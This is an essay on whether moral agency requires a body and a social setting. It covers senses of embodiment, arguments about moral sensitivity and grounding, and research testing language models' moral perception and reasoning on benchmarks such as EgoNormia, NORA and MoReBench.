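# Whether moral agents need a body and a social setting

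## What it means for a moral agent to be embodied and situated

Moral philosophers and cognitive scientists study whether a moral agent needs a body and a social setting, as do researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. A moral agent is a being that can act on moral reasons and whose actions can be right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or harm in a way that matters morally. Most adults are both, while a newborn is a patient but not yet an agent. A machine might conceivably be an agent without being a patient.

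Humans are the only moral agents that everyone recognises. They have bodies that feel, tire and can get hurt, and they live among people whose trust they can lose. Because humans have all these features together, it is hard to tell which of them morality needs. Machines can have some without the others. An artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into account in what it decides and does. Some are robots, while others are purely digital systems, which take in and produce text, images or software actions but do not control a body that senses and moves. The best known of these digital systems are language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as assistants or agents.

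Wendell Wallach, a scholar of technology ethics at Yale, asked an audience at the Carnegie Council what a care robot should do when homebound people reject the medicines it brings them several times a day. In a similar case, a woman who is recovering at home and refuses her evening medicine might be attended by a human nurse, a care robot or a text-only assistant on her phone. The nurse sees that supper is untouched and remembers that the last new pill made the woman sick. The robot has cameras, microphones and an arm that can hold out a glass of water. The text-only assistant has the words "I'm not taking it tonight" and whatever else she chooses to type.

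All three might respond well by asking her why, explaining what a missed dose does, leaving the decision with her and offering to call the doctor. Their moral performance would then be equal, because moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers or actions, for whatever reason. Moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test for moral competence, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the two terms to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of it on some occasion.

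A simple care robot can perform well without being morally competent. Its designers can foresee that patients will refuse medication, as Yale Scientific points out in explaining Wallach's ideas, and program the response directly. The difference between performance and competence shows when the case changes. Suppose a patient refuses because the pills are the wrong colour and she suspects a mix-up at the pharmacy. An agent responding to her reasons will now do something different, starting with checking the label, while one running a refusal routine will go on respecting her autonomy. Language models raise a subtler version of this worry, which Haas and colleagues named the facsimile problem. As *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it, a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

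This definition of competence doesn't mention a body or feelings. Some writers use the word more strictly, for agents that also have motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and current language models do not qualify in that sense. But requiring concern by definition would settle half the question about bodies without argument. May uses the less strict definition and still doubts that current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

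### Wallach and Allen's list

In machine ethics, the question of whether moral agents need bodies goes back to a list of human faculties. When Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2009, people who thought about building moral machines mostly considered either writing an ethical theory into the machine as rules or letting the machine learn right from wrong by experience. Wallach and Allen thought both strategies would fall short without a set of faculties that humans already have. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach calls these faculties "supra-rational", meaning beyond the ability to reason, and names emotions, consciousness, social acumen and embodiment in an environment. Elsewhere he adds empathy, theory of mind (the capacity to recognise that other people have beliefs and intentions of their own) and a grasp of what information means. The list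 also includes sociability, which means reading social cues and answering with cues that other people understand.

Embodiment differs from theory of mind and empathy because it is something an agent has rather than something it does. It is a requirement for moral agency only if an agent needs a body to do some of what moral agency involves. Wallach (2007) argued that certain forms of moral reasoning do require a body, so disembodied computers cannot make some moral decisions. He did not expect this to be a problem for driverless trains or investment software, but he did for systems that deal directly with people, which would include a phone assistant. DeBaets (2014) went further and argued that no machine can be a moral agent at all without a physical body, adaptive learning, empathy in action and an orientation toward the good. She also thought that people could probably build machines that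 meet these conditions.

Wallach's claim is in some tension with the rest of the programme. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) set aside whether a machine could be a genuine moral agent and aimed only at machines that act like one. According to Philosophy Now's review, *Moral Machines* takes the same attitude and treats functional equivalence of behaviour as what can matter. By that standard, a machine needs a body only if nothing else can do the body's job, an empirical question that nobody had looked into very far. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen noted that engineers had begun work on emotional skills, sociability, theory of mind and embodied cognition, but that none of these projects was aimed at moral decisions. The same paper's list of probable prerequisites for full moral agency includes a sense of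 self, theory of mind, an understanding of meaning and a functional kind of consciousness, but not embodiment.

### Senses of embodiment

Part of the trouble is that "embodied" is used very loosely. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorted its uses in cognitive science into six senses, which differ greatly in what qualifies as embodied.

The weakest sense of embodiment requires only that a system and its environment affect each other. On one definition that Ziemke discusses, a system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some possible states of each can disturb the state of the other. Stan Franklin, a computer scientist, used the idea to argue that software with no physical body can still be embodied. The text-only assistant meets this definition, since the woman's messages change its state and its replies may change what she does. So does a granite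 outcrop in the Antarctic, since the wind wears it down and it deflects the wind. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026) uses the term just as broadly, though for different reasons, and counts data centres, energy grids and chat interfaces as the bodies of AI systems. There may be good reasons to use the term this way, but every candidate then has a body, so requiring one cannot rule any of them out. Adding a requirement about the system's history is of limited help. Alexander Riegler proposed that a system is embodied if it gained its competence in the environment where it developed, and he accepted that computer programs could qualify.

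Requiring a physical body excludes the software but includes chairs, so most people who want this sense of embodiment also require sensors and motors. In the ordinary sense of the word, then, an embodied agent has a body through which it senses and acts. The robot meets this definition, but the assistant doesn't. Ziemke declined to make this a separate category because he found it hard to say what distinguishes a sensor from any other channel of influence. This difficulty matters in practice, because if the assistant were connected to a blood-pressure cuff and a motorised pill dispenser, it would no longer be obvious that it lacks a body.

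A stronger sense of embodiment requires a living body. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, meaning that they continually produce their own components and so maintain their own organisation. A robot's parts come from a factory and its purposes from its designers. So far only organisms are embodied in this sense, although Ziemke leaves room for future machines made of self-repairing materials. Being alive is appealing as a condition for moral agency because a living body is vulnerable. The nurse can fall ill and die, and so has something to lose. But bacteria are also alive, and Ziemke objects that equating life with cognition fails to explain what makes human cognition special. The same objection applies to equating life with moral capacity.

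Finally, a body may do part of the thinking itself, besides delivering information to the mind and carrying out its decisions. In a study by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that Ziemke cites, players of the video game Tetris prepared their decisions by making movements to work out things they could have worked out in their heads. Ziemke also describes a small wheeled robot that imitated the way crickets find a calling mate. Its builders set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, and the spacing alone did some of the sorting of sounds that the robot would otherwise have had to compute. This is the most demanding claim about how closely body and mind are tied, but it doesn't require a living body, since the cricket robot is a machine.

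### What "situated" adds

An agent is situated when it acts within a particular, changing physical and social setting instead of judging a finished description of one. People are usually both situated and embodied, so the two are easy to confuse. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks used two machines to distinguish them. An airline reservation system is situated, since it responds to requests as they come in and its answers vary as its database changes, but it interacts with the world only through messages. An industrial robot that spray-paints car parts has a body and compensates for gravity, but it repeats the same motions without perceiving the shape of the part it is painting. Brooks wanted robots to be both situated and embodied. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to his wider programme, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments, and that researchers can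 study complete agents there without building a robot.

A purely digital system can be situated. Suppose a language model reads a paragraph that begins "A patient refuses her medication" and is asked what the nurse should do. It is judging a description in which someone else has already decided what to mention. If it instead talks with the patient through the evening while she changes her story, it is situated, though only weakly. Conversely, an ethicist who reads about the case in a seminar has a body but is not situated in the case. If a model handles the written case well and the live one badly, its lack of a body is only one possible explanation.

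### Three ways of depending on a body

The word "depends" in "Moral competence depends on a body" is also ambiguous. The nurse's ability to see that the woman is in pain can illustrate this.

The dependence is developmental if the nurse needed a body to acquire this ability. Perhaps she knows what a wince means because she has winced. Florka makes a developmental claim about machines in *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency*, where he suggests that they may need embodied interaction with the world to acquire the concepts for recognising what is morally relevant. The dependence is causal if her body influences how she uses the ability. For example, she might miss the wince at the end of a double shift because she is hungry and her back aches. The dependence is constitutive if her body is part of the ability itself. On that view, seeing someone's pain partly consists in something like a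 small flinch of one's own, and a nurse without the flinch would only be working out that the woman was in pain.

Causal, constitutive and developmental claims about the body's role in moral judgment need different evidence. Researchers can test for causal dependence by changing something about the body and observing whether the judgment changes. Even a total effect would not prove the constitutive claim that the body is part of moral judgment. Hunger affects mental arithmetic, and lack of oxygen stops it altogether, but nobody concludes that hunger or oxygen is part of arithmetic. A causal effect on an adult also doesn't show how she learned to make moral judgments.

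Developmental evidence shows only how humans learn, and another kind of learner might acquire the same capacity differently. Even humans may need a body to acquire a capacity but not to use it later, as when a child who learned to count on her fingers can eventually count without them. Constitutive claims are the hardest to establish because they depend on a view of what the capacity is. Suppose the care robot reliably detects pain from posture and voice, with nothing resembling a flinch. Whether it has the nurse's ability or a substitute for it depends on whether the ability is defined by what it achieves or by how people do it, and experiments on nurses can't settle that alone.

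### The parts of moral competence

The answer may well differ from one part of moral competence to another, so it matters how one divides it. Existing divisions lean toward judgment. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define moral competence as an ability to act, and then measure identifying morally relevant features, weighting them, assigning reasons to them, reaching a coherent verdict and recognising when information is missing. All of that can happen in an armchair. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities (2026)* separates moral judgment from motivation and from carrying a decision out, which it describes as acting in the face of fear, risk or opposition. That is a peculiar thing to ask of a language model, but deciding and doing do come apart, and at the woman's bedside more than these is involved:

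- Noticing. Moral sensitivity is the skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally, and how. The untouched supper may matter; the pattern on the plate does not.
- Reasoning about what has been noticed, and reaching a judgment. Language models look strongest in this part: in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning? (2026)*, leading models produced 83–89% of the considerations in human-written marking guides for moral cases. The open issue is grounding, the connection between symbols or words and what they are about.
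- Feeling. Human emotion is bound up with interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing and hunger. A machine might have functional emotions, internal states that influence its behaviour as an emotion would, with no claim that it feels anything.
- Caring how things go for the woman, as opposed to caring about (or merely scoring well on) the answer.
- Acting in time, while she changes her mind, bursts into tears or falls asleep.
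- Following norms. A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and think others expect it of them. How hard a visitor may press an adult to swallow a pill is partly a matter of such rules, and they differ between households.
- Earning her trust, and winning it back after a mistake.
- Answering for what one did if the missed dose turns out to have harmed her: explaining it, taking the blame where blame is due, and making amends.

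## Noticing what matters in a situation

A nurse can know that patients may refuse treatment, and know what a missed dose does, and still handle a refusal badly because she mistakes the patient's fear for stubbornness. Her principles are sound, but she has misread the situation. Philosophers treat moral sensitivity as the first step of moral judgment because the later steps can only draw on what the agent has noticed.

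One recent argument that machines lack moral sensitivity has little to do with the senses, even though noticing seems to be the part of moral competence most likely to need a body, because people notice things with their eyes, ears and hands.

### Graff's argument

The philosopher Joris Graff, in *Moral Sensitivity and the Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2024), draws on four philosophers influenced by Aristotle: John McDowell, David Wiggins, Stuart Hampshire and Martha Nussbaum. All of them thought that acting well depends on a practical skill of seeing what matters in a particular situation. Graff's argument about machines runs roughly as follows:

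1. Judging well across many different situations takes moral sensitivity.
2. Nobody can write moral sensitivity down as a set of rules.
3. A machine that applies fixed rules therefore lacks it.
4. A machine that learns from examples could generalise from them in many ways. Humans generalise appropriately because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life, the common activities and reactions that rules and language rest on.
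5. Machines do not share that form of life, so training on examples doesn't give them moral sensitivity either.

Graff allows that machines may still manage in limited areas of public morality where the skill matters less.

The sensitivity in the first premise doesn't involve a body, although it is described in the language of perception. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) described a kind person as someone who reliably notices what a situation requires, and called this sensitivity "a sort of perceptual capacity". It takes more than sympathy. Suppose the woman's daughter rings to ask whether her mother has taken her pill. The daughter will be upset if the nurse won't say, but the woman has a right to keep the matter private, and a kind nurse has to see that the right matters more here. McDowell concluded that a virtuous person has a single complex sensitivity to all such requirements,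 rather than separate ones for kindness and fairness. Someone who read about the phone call in a letter could see that the right matters more just as well as someone in the room.

The premise about rules doesn't concern a body either. McDowell followed Aristotle in holding that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. However carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would sometimes seem wrong even to them. This is a problem for engineers who want to program an ethical theory into a machine, but much less of one for language models, which don't produce their answers by working through a list of moral principles. A neural network is a program, but its rules specify arithmetic, not how to be kind or when to keep a promise. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, try to exclude trained systems as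 well by arguing that practical wisdom is based on neither rules nor generalisations. If they are right, putting the same network inside a robot wouldn't give it practical wisdom.

Graff's premise about examples builds on a puzzle of Wittgenstein's that McDowell also uses. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, and then continues with 1004, 1008. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted both the teacher's rule and whatever he was actually doing. A machine that has handled a thousand bedside cases well may likewise get the next one wrong. But so may the nurse, and McDowell was talking about people. He wanted to undermine the assumption that consistent behaviour must come from following some universal principle. *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi 2025) also traces this assumption through his essay.

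The argument depends on how much of the human form of life a machine needs to share. Some of it is bodily. People get hungry, hurt and tired in much the same ways, which helps them agree about which things are alike. But much of it is talk. People complain, apologise, tell each other off and argue about whether an excuse was good enough, and language models have trained on enormous amounts of this. Whether text preserves enough of this shared life for a model to generalise as people do is partly an empirical question. Graff's argument gives a reason to expect strange failures in unfamiliar cases, but no reason to think that only a body could prevent them.

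Other philosophers connect noticing to the body more directly. Florka suggests that if empathy is involved in how humans develop moral sensitivity, a machine may need a capacity for shared embodied experience. Nussbaum, in her essay *The Discernment of Perception*, argued that emotion is part of seeing a situation properly. In her view, someone who registers that the most important person in her life has died, but feels nothing, hasn't fully taken it in. If Nussbaum is right, noticing what matters requires a body to the extent that emotion does.

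McDowell's own standard is also demanding. If the nurse is longing to go home after a double shift, and weighs her tiredness against the woman's distress before deciding to stay, she has shown only self-control. McDowell thought that for a fully kind nurse, the distress would silence the tiredness, so that for the moment being tired wouldn't count as a reason to leave at all. Someone who sees the distress and leaves anyway has therefore not seen quite what the kind nurse sees. On this view, neither a person nor a machine could demonstrate moral sensitivity by listing the relevant features. The experiments on language models measure only whether the models pick out the features that matter.

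### What a written case has already done

Even the ability to notice what matters in a situation is hard to measure with text. The philosopher Seth Lazar wrote in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026) that anyone who has reduced a real situation to under 500 words has already done almost all the work of moral sensitivity.

Kilov and colleagues, including Lazar, describe how a written case directs readers to what matters. Someone writing up the bedside case will keep the untouched supper and leave out the wallpaper. The writer may say that the nurse "pressured" the woman or "respected" her wishes, words that already contain a moral assessment. The writer will probably end by asking whether the nurse should insist, so the reader learns that there is a moral decision to make and what the options are. Readers also assume that writers mention things for a reason, so they will infer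 that a supper tray in a four-sentence story matters, whereas someone at the bedside would see the tray as one of fifty objects.

For *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to test how much difference this help made. In the first, six language models answered questions about twelve cases from published datasets. The questions covered the five abilities the group measures, from identifying relevant features to recognising missing information. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human answer for each case. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs without being told which came from a machine. Four of the six models did better than the human writers at identifying relevant features, and no model did significantly worse on any of the five abilities.

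The second experiment used twelve new cases from an unpublished collection, edited to remove morally loaded language and bury the relevant features among irrelevant details. The researchers also added answers from professional philosophers. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat did significantly worse than the lay writers at identifying what mattered, while the other three models did about as well. In the researchers' statistical model, Claude's answers won about 41% of comparisons with the human answer, down from about 53% in the first experiment. The philosophers did no better than the lay writers.

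The reversal is real but not very large, and its cause is uncertain. The second set of cases differed from the first in origin and wording as well as in the amount of irrelevant detail, so that detail may not fully explain it. Twelve cases is also very few. Lazar now thinks the dataset was too small, and he doubts how much to trust raters, who tend to be swayed by length and style.

His group's later test uses no human raters. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 computer-generated cases. They asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated emotional story or an unrelated chat history. A model that tracks what matters should produce two lists with nearly the same content.

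The researchers compared the lists with software that converts text into numbers, so that passages with similar meanings receive high similarity scores. A model's answers to two unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average. Its answers to the clean and cluttered versions of the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The clutter often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. Scores for a much weaker model, included as a check, sometimes fell to the level of unrelated cases.

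Lazar says that moral sensitivity in written cases "basically seems solved", though he adds that the test may be too easy. There are two reasons to take that concern seriously. First, a model that gave every case the same bland list would get a perfect score for stability, as the researchers acknowledge, and a model that missed the same crucial feature both times would also do well. Second, the researchers used a dictionary of moral words to filter the cases and preferred the clearest examples of each moral theme, so they selected for the loaded language that the earlier experiment had removed. The newer models may well be better at noticing what matters, but the wording of the cases also gave them more help.

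A model may list the same features of a situation each time but weigh them differently, and so reach different decisions. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. After unpleasant stories, one small model's probability of choosing the right action in clear-cut cases fell by more than 30% on average. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, mostly showed no significant change when judging other people's conduct. Kilov and colleagues reused these stories in their larger test, but they examined which features the models listed, not what the models decided.

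### First-person video

Video gives less help than a written description in picking out what matters, because a camera also records irrelevant details. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from clips that people recorded with wearable cameras during everyday activities. For each clip, an AI model proposed one suitable next action for the wearer and three tempting alternatives, with a justification for each. The fifth option was "none". The researchers discarded questions that models could answer without seeing the clip, and two people checked the rest. This left 1,853 questions about 1,077 videos. One video shows a hiking partner stuck in mud, where keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping.

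The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. The models clearly did badly, although the selection process exaggerates the gap somewhat because it removed questions that models found easy and kept those on which people agreed.

Rezaei and colleagues also gave some models a detailed written description in place of the video. GPT-4o scored 39.8% with the video and only 21.0% with the description. Text would normally make the task easier, and *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o did better on stories (98.75%) than on images (92.5%) about the same five norms. The difference probably depends on who writes the text, since a description only helps if its writer has noticed what matters. Another AI model, which did poorly on the test, wrote the EgoNormia descriptions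 and probably left out details whose importance it hadn't recognised.

It is less clear whether the models failed to see or failed to understand what they saw. Rezaei and colleagues examined the reasoning behind answers to 100 questions and attributed over 70% of the errors to normative reasoning and under 25% to perception. Results from *NormViz* (2026), a test of whether behaviour in an image is acceptable in a given country, also suggest that perception is only part of the problem. Help with the visual side improved the models' scores, but the best still reached only 45.3%. McDowell would have objected to separating seeing from understanding, because he rejected the idea that a virtuous person first perceives neutral facts and then applies a moral principle to them. A model that reports only "woman, bed, full plate" has made no obvious mistake about the objects, but it has failed to notice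 that the woman is frightened.

The 54% is a result for 2025 models, and newer models handle first-person video much better. On *EgoActionBench* (2026), which tests how well models describe the actions in such videos, GPT-6 Astra beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on every measure. Models' ability to notice norms seems to lag behind. For *NormAct* (2026), researchers trained a model specifically to identify the unspoken norm in an image of a scene, which it did in 67.3% of 550 scenarios. In *NormGym* (2026), where agents had to discover norms through interaction, Claude Opus 5 completed nearly all its tasks but met the combined standard for task and norms only 55% of the time, compared with 88% for people.

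### NORA and the missing human baseline

EgoNormia's answers are also a problem. In *NORA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people review them and found frequent disagreement. In one clip the camera wearer is mowing a lawn, and the official answer is to rake up the clippings. That's sensible later, but the immediate task is to keep mowing safely. The published version of EgoNormia does include a smaller set of 200 verified questions. Li and colleagues' more basic objection to multiple choice is that real situations don't come with a list of options. Offering five actions gives the model part of what it would otherwise have to notice for itself, just as a written case does.

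In NORA, a model watches about five seconds of video as still frames and has to propose reasonable next actions itself. It may also have to say which visible facts support which reasons, and which reasons support which actions. Researchers annotated 190 clips in this way, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each, and allowed several reasonable actions per clip. A model receives one score for matching their actions, one for matching their facts, and one for connecting facts, reasons and actions correctly. The overall score is the cube root of their product, so a model can't make up for poor actions by describing the scene well.

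GPT-5.2 scored highest of the twelve models, at 0.385 out of 1. Most models were better at finding relevant facts than at producing the full range of reasonable actions. They also sometimes missed small cues about how people were interacting. In a badminton clip, the wearer holds the shuttlecock out to a nearby player. One model recognised the game but missed the handover, so it predicted a serve across the net and justified it with general remarks about keeping the rally going.

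A score of 0.385 is hard to judge because it isn't a percentage of anything and, as Lazar says, the group has no human baseline to compare it with. Li and colleagues did run a small pilot in which three people each watched 30 clips and gave one action, one fact and one reason. Their actions matched the annotations with an average score of 0.257, lower than any of the twelve models scored when asked only for an action. This doesn't show that the models are better at noticing, because the participants gave short answers, saw the clips in a different format and in some cases didn't know the activity. In a climbing scene, they took a huddle for a group ritual or game, while the annotators had focused on how the wearer should move through the crowd. The pilot does show that a reasonable person can score badly on NORA, so a model's low score is weak evidence that it lacks moral sensitivity.

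### What a camera, a movable viewpoint and touch add

A camera gives an agent details that nobody has chosen to describe to it. If the woman points her phone at the room, a successor to the text-only assistant might see the untouched supper without her mentioning it. This is an important advantage, but it requires an image, not a body. A camera also doesn't put the model in the position of the person wearing it. *EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a pilot in which researchers gave 543 EgoNormia questions an extra option that described something happening in the scene. Models often chose that option and their accuracy fell, but adding a random action had no such effect. The models seem to have confused what was happening in front of the wearer with what the wearer should do.

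Recorded video is also limited because the person wearing the camera has already decided where to look. When the nurse turns from the woman's face to the supper tray, anyone watching the recording benefits from her decision to look there. An agent with a movable viewpoint has to make these decisions itself. It can check the label on the bottle, look in the bin for yesterday's pills, or come closer when the woman mumbles.

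An assistant without a camera can also gather information through questions, such as whether she has eaten. Some models are quite good at this. In the second experiment of *Discerning What Matters*, Gemini 1.5 Flash was worse than lay writers at identifying relevant features but better at specifying what further information was needed. But the answers depend on what the woman has noticed and is willing to say. If she is confused, or ashamed that she can't open the bottle, her answers may never reveal the problem. A body in the ordinary sense, one that senses and moves, makes a real difference here. It need not be complex or alive, since a camera on wheels would be enough to check the bin.

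Touch can reveal things that neither the woman nor a camera would, such as a fever, a weak grip or a tender stomach. A thermometer or pressure sensor can measure some of these. But to find out where it hurts, the nurse has to press, watch for a wince and stop in time, so the agent needs some part that can reach her and respond. A robot could have such a part. The case for a living body would need a further claim, for instance that only an agent that has been in pain can understand the wince. That is Florka's developmental claim, or Nussbaum's about emotion, and giving a robot better sensors would neither satisfy nor refute it.

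## Learning moral concepts and reasoning about cases from text

An agent that notices the woman is frightened still has to understand what fear is and work out what difference her fear should make. The nurse learned about fear partly by being afraid, whereas a language model learned about it from what people have written. Philosophers disagree about whether text can teach a moral concept, and researchers have begun to measure how well models reason with whatever concepts they have.

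### The grounding objection

Doubts about learning concepts from text usually go back to the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would find every word defined only by more Chinese words. At some point, words have to connect to the things they are about.

The argument applies to moral words as follows. A child learns the word "pain" by hurting herself while the adults around her use it, and "humiliation" by going hot in the face while other children laugh. These experiences give the words their meaning, while a definition only links them to other words. A system trained only on text has the links without the experiences, so it can use "pain" correctly in a sentence but lacks the concept. Moral reasoning consists largely of applying such concepts, so the system can't reason morally,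 however sensible its sentences are.

The conclusion is too broad, because much of moral reasoning uses concepts with little bodily content. Promising, consent and ownership mostly concern who may do what to whom. Even humiliation is only partly a feeling. If hospital staff leave an anaesthetised patient undressed in a corridor, they degrade her although she feels nothing. Pain is a better example for the objection, but how people learn the word may not determine what it means. A midwife who has never given birth can know a great deal about labour pain, including how long it lasts and what relieves it. A defender of the objection can reply that she understands it by drawing on other pains she has had, whereas a language model has had none.

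Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Meaning*, emphasize action instead of feeling. In their account, a living creature's brain models the world to control what happens to its body. The creature predicts what it will sense if it acts in a certain way, then acts and finds out whether it was right. The nurse, for example, expects moving the glass closer to help, but the woman turns her head away, and the nurse understands the refusal differently. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that genuine understanding depends on this kind of testing. Generative AI learns passively from records of other people's dealings with the world and never intervenes to check what it has learned.

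This version of the objection is easier to answer. Developers now train language models as agents that run code, get errors and try again, so the models test some expectations by acting, although mostly on software. But Pezzulo and colleagues also describe how a living creature's actions keep it alive, and the models' actions don't do this.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that there could in principle be pure thinkers, beings that think without being able to sense anything, though there would be significant limits on what they could think about. He concludes that language models' lack of senses doesn't prove that they can't think, but he doesn't argue that they can. The limits on pure thinkers matter a good deal for moral concepts. A pure thinker might understand that breaking a promise lets down someone who relied on it, and still have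 no idea what being in pain is like.

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that an intelligent agent needs grounding but not a body. They define grounding as giving symbols consistent values that depend on something outside the symbols, and embodiment as being present in physical space. They divide intelligence into motivation, prediction, understanding of causes and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone. The other three require an environment that responds to the agent. An agent must act and see what changes to understand causes, and it must be able to tell better outcomes from worse ones to pursue a goal or learn. But they argue that a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of this.

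Their example is a language model whose task is to earn money online. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, compares what each method earns and adjusts. A human helper transfers the money and gets past the checks that websites use to keep bots out. The example is fairly convincing about earning money, although the agent depends on someone with a body for these two steps.

The implications for morality are less clear. Ma and Narayanan deliberately leave feelings out of their definition of intelligence and allow that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent. An agent that sells code can check its balance to see how it is doing, but a text-only assistant that has treated the woman badly has no equally clear signal. She may stop replying, but people stop replying for many reasons. Developers do train models on human ratings of their answers, and Ma and Narayanan count this as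 grounding. But raters usually judge the reply itself, not what happened to the person who followed it.

### What text preserves

The dictionary comparison may also underestimate what can be learned from text, because people's writing reflects how the world they live in is organised. Ma and Narayanan describe disagreement in the literature. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system can't derive real-world meaning from manipulating text alone. However, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2024) found that language models develop internal representations of space and time, and Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have argued that the words of a text-only model can refer to things outside language.

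*Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with existing human ratings. Some scales measured general qualities, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others measured how strongly people experience it through each sense, or which parts of the body they use to interact with it. The models agreed best with people on the general scales, less well on the sensory ones and least on the ones about bodily movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on scales related to vision.

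Text probably preserves the meaning of much of the moral vocabulary well, though Xu and colleagues weren't studying moral words in particular. People write constantly about what matters in a betrayal: how bad it was, who betrayed whom and how things went between them afterwards. The meanings of "pain", "nausea" and "exhaustion" depend more on bodily experience, so a model's grasp of them is likely to be weaker. This could affect its judgment in small ways. The nurse knows roughly how much worse it is to swallow a large dry pill with a sore throat, but a model depends on somebody having mentioned it in writing, which people seldom do when everyone around them already knows it.

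Ratings are limited evidence of what a model understands. A model might predict that people associate kicking with legs without understanding what a kick is, or it might rate a word oddly but otherwise use it well. The improvement from images also weakens the case that a body is necessary, since a model can train on pictures without having one. The evidence suggests that text-trained systems have incomplete versions of some moral concepts, which is a much weaker claim than that they have none.

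### Why good answers are weak evidence

According to UAB Reporter, recent studies found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, and even to that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* that such findings show moral performance but not competence, and they describe three obstacles to testing for competence.

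One difficulty in testing models' moral reasoning is the facsimile problem, the possibility that a model imitates such reasoning without doing it. This is hard to rule out because models have trained on most of the moral test questions that experts have devised, along with commentary on the answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want testers to invent cases that no model has seen, and suggest one about artificial insemination that complicates the relationships within a family.

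The second obstacle is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and context determines which of them count. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but is fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A tester can change such details one at a time and see whether the model responds to the right ones. Models sometimes respond to irrelevant ones. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or called for a brief reply in their own words.

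Finally, moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so no single set of correct answers is enough to test a system used worldwide. Haas and colleagues think that addressing this may take an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Putting the model inside a robot would not remove any of these obstacles.

Most existing tests don't overcome these difficulties. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models. The vast majority used ready-made cases that highlight the morally relevant details. Most also compared the model's answers with supposedly correct ones, even though reasonable people disagree about many of the cases. The evaluations focused more on verdicts than on the quality of the reasoning, and few examined whether a user could steer a model towards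 a different ethical framework.

### MoReBench and the marking guides

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2026) is designed to score a model's moral reasoning rather than its verdict. According to a summary of the project by Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote marking guides for 1,000 cases, with 23,018 criteria in all. Each criterion has a weight between −3, for a serious fault, and +3, for something essential. A second language model checks the first model's reasoning against each criterion separately.

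The models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those about logical process, which cover how well they weigh one consideration against another. In one case, students rely too much on an AI chess tutor and are no longer learning to think, but if the tutor helps them less, they could do worse in an important tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted the threat to learning but stopped considering it before reaching an answer. GPT-5-mini identified the trade-off and proposed adjusting the amount of help. Scores on the test had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics or coding.

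A low score for logical process doesn't always mean poor reasoning. Handoko and colleagues suggest that larger models may do some of the weighing without writing it down, and some developers release only a summary of what a model wrote while thinking. The judge also makes mistakes. It scored about 76 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with expert labels.

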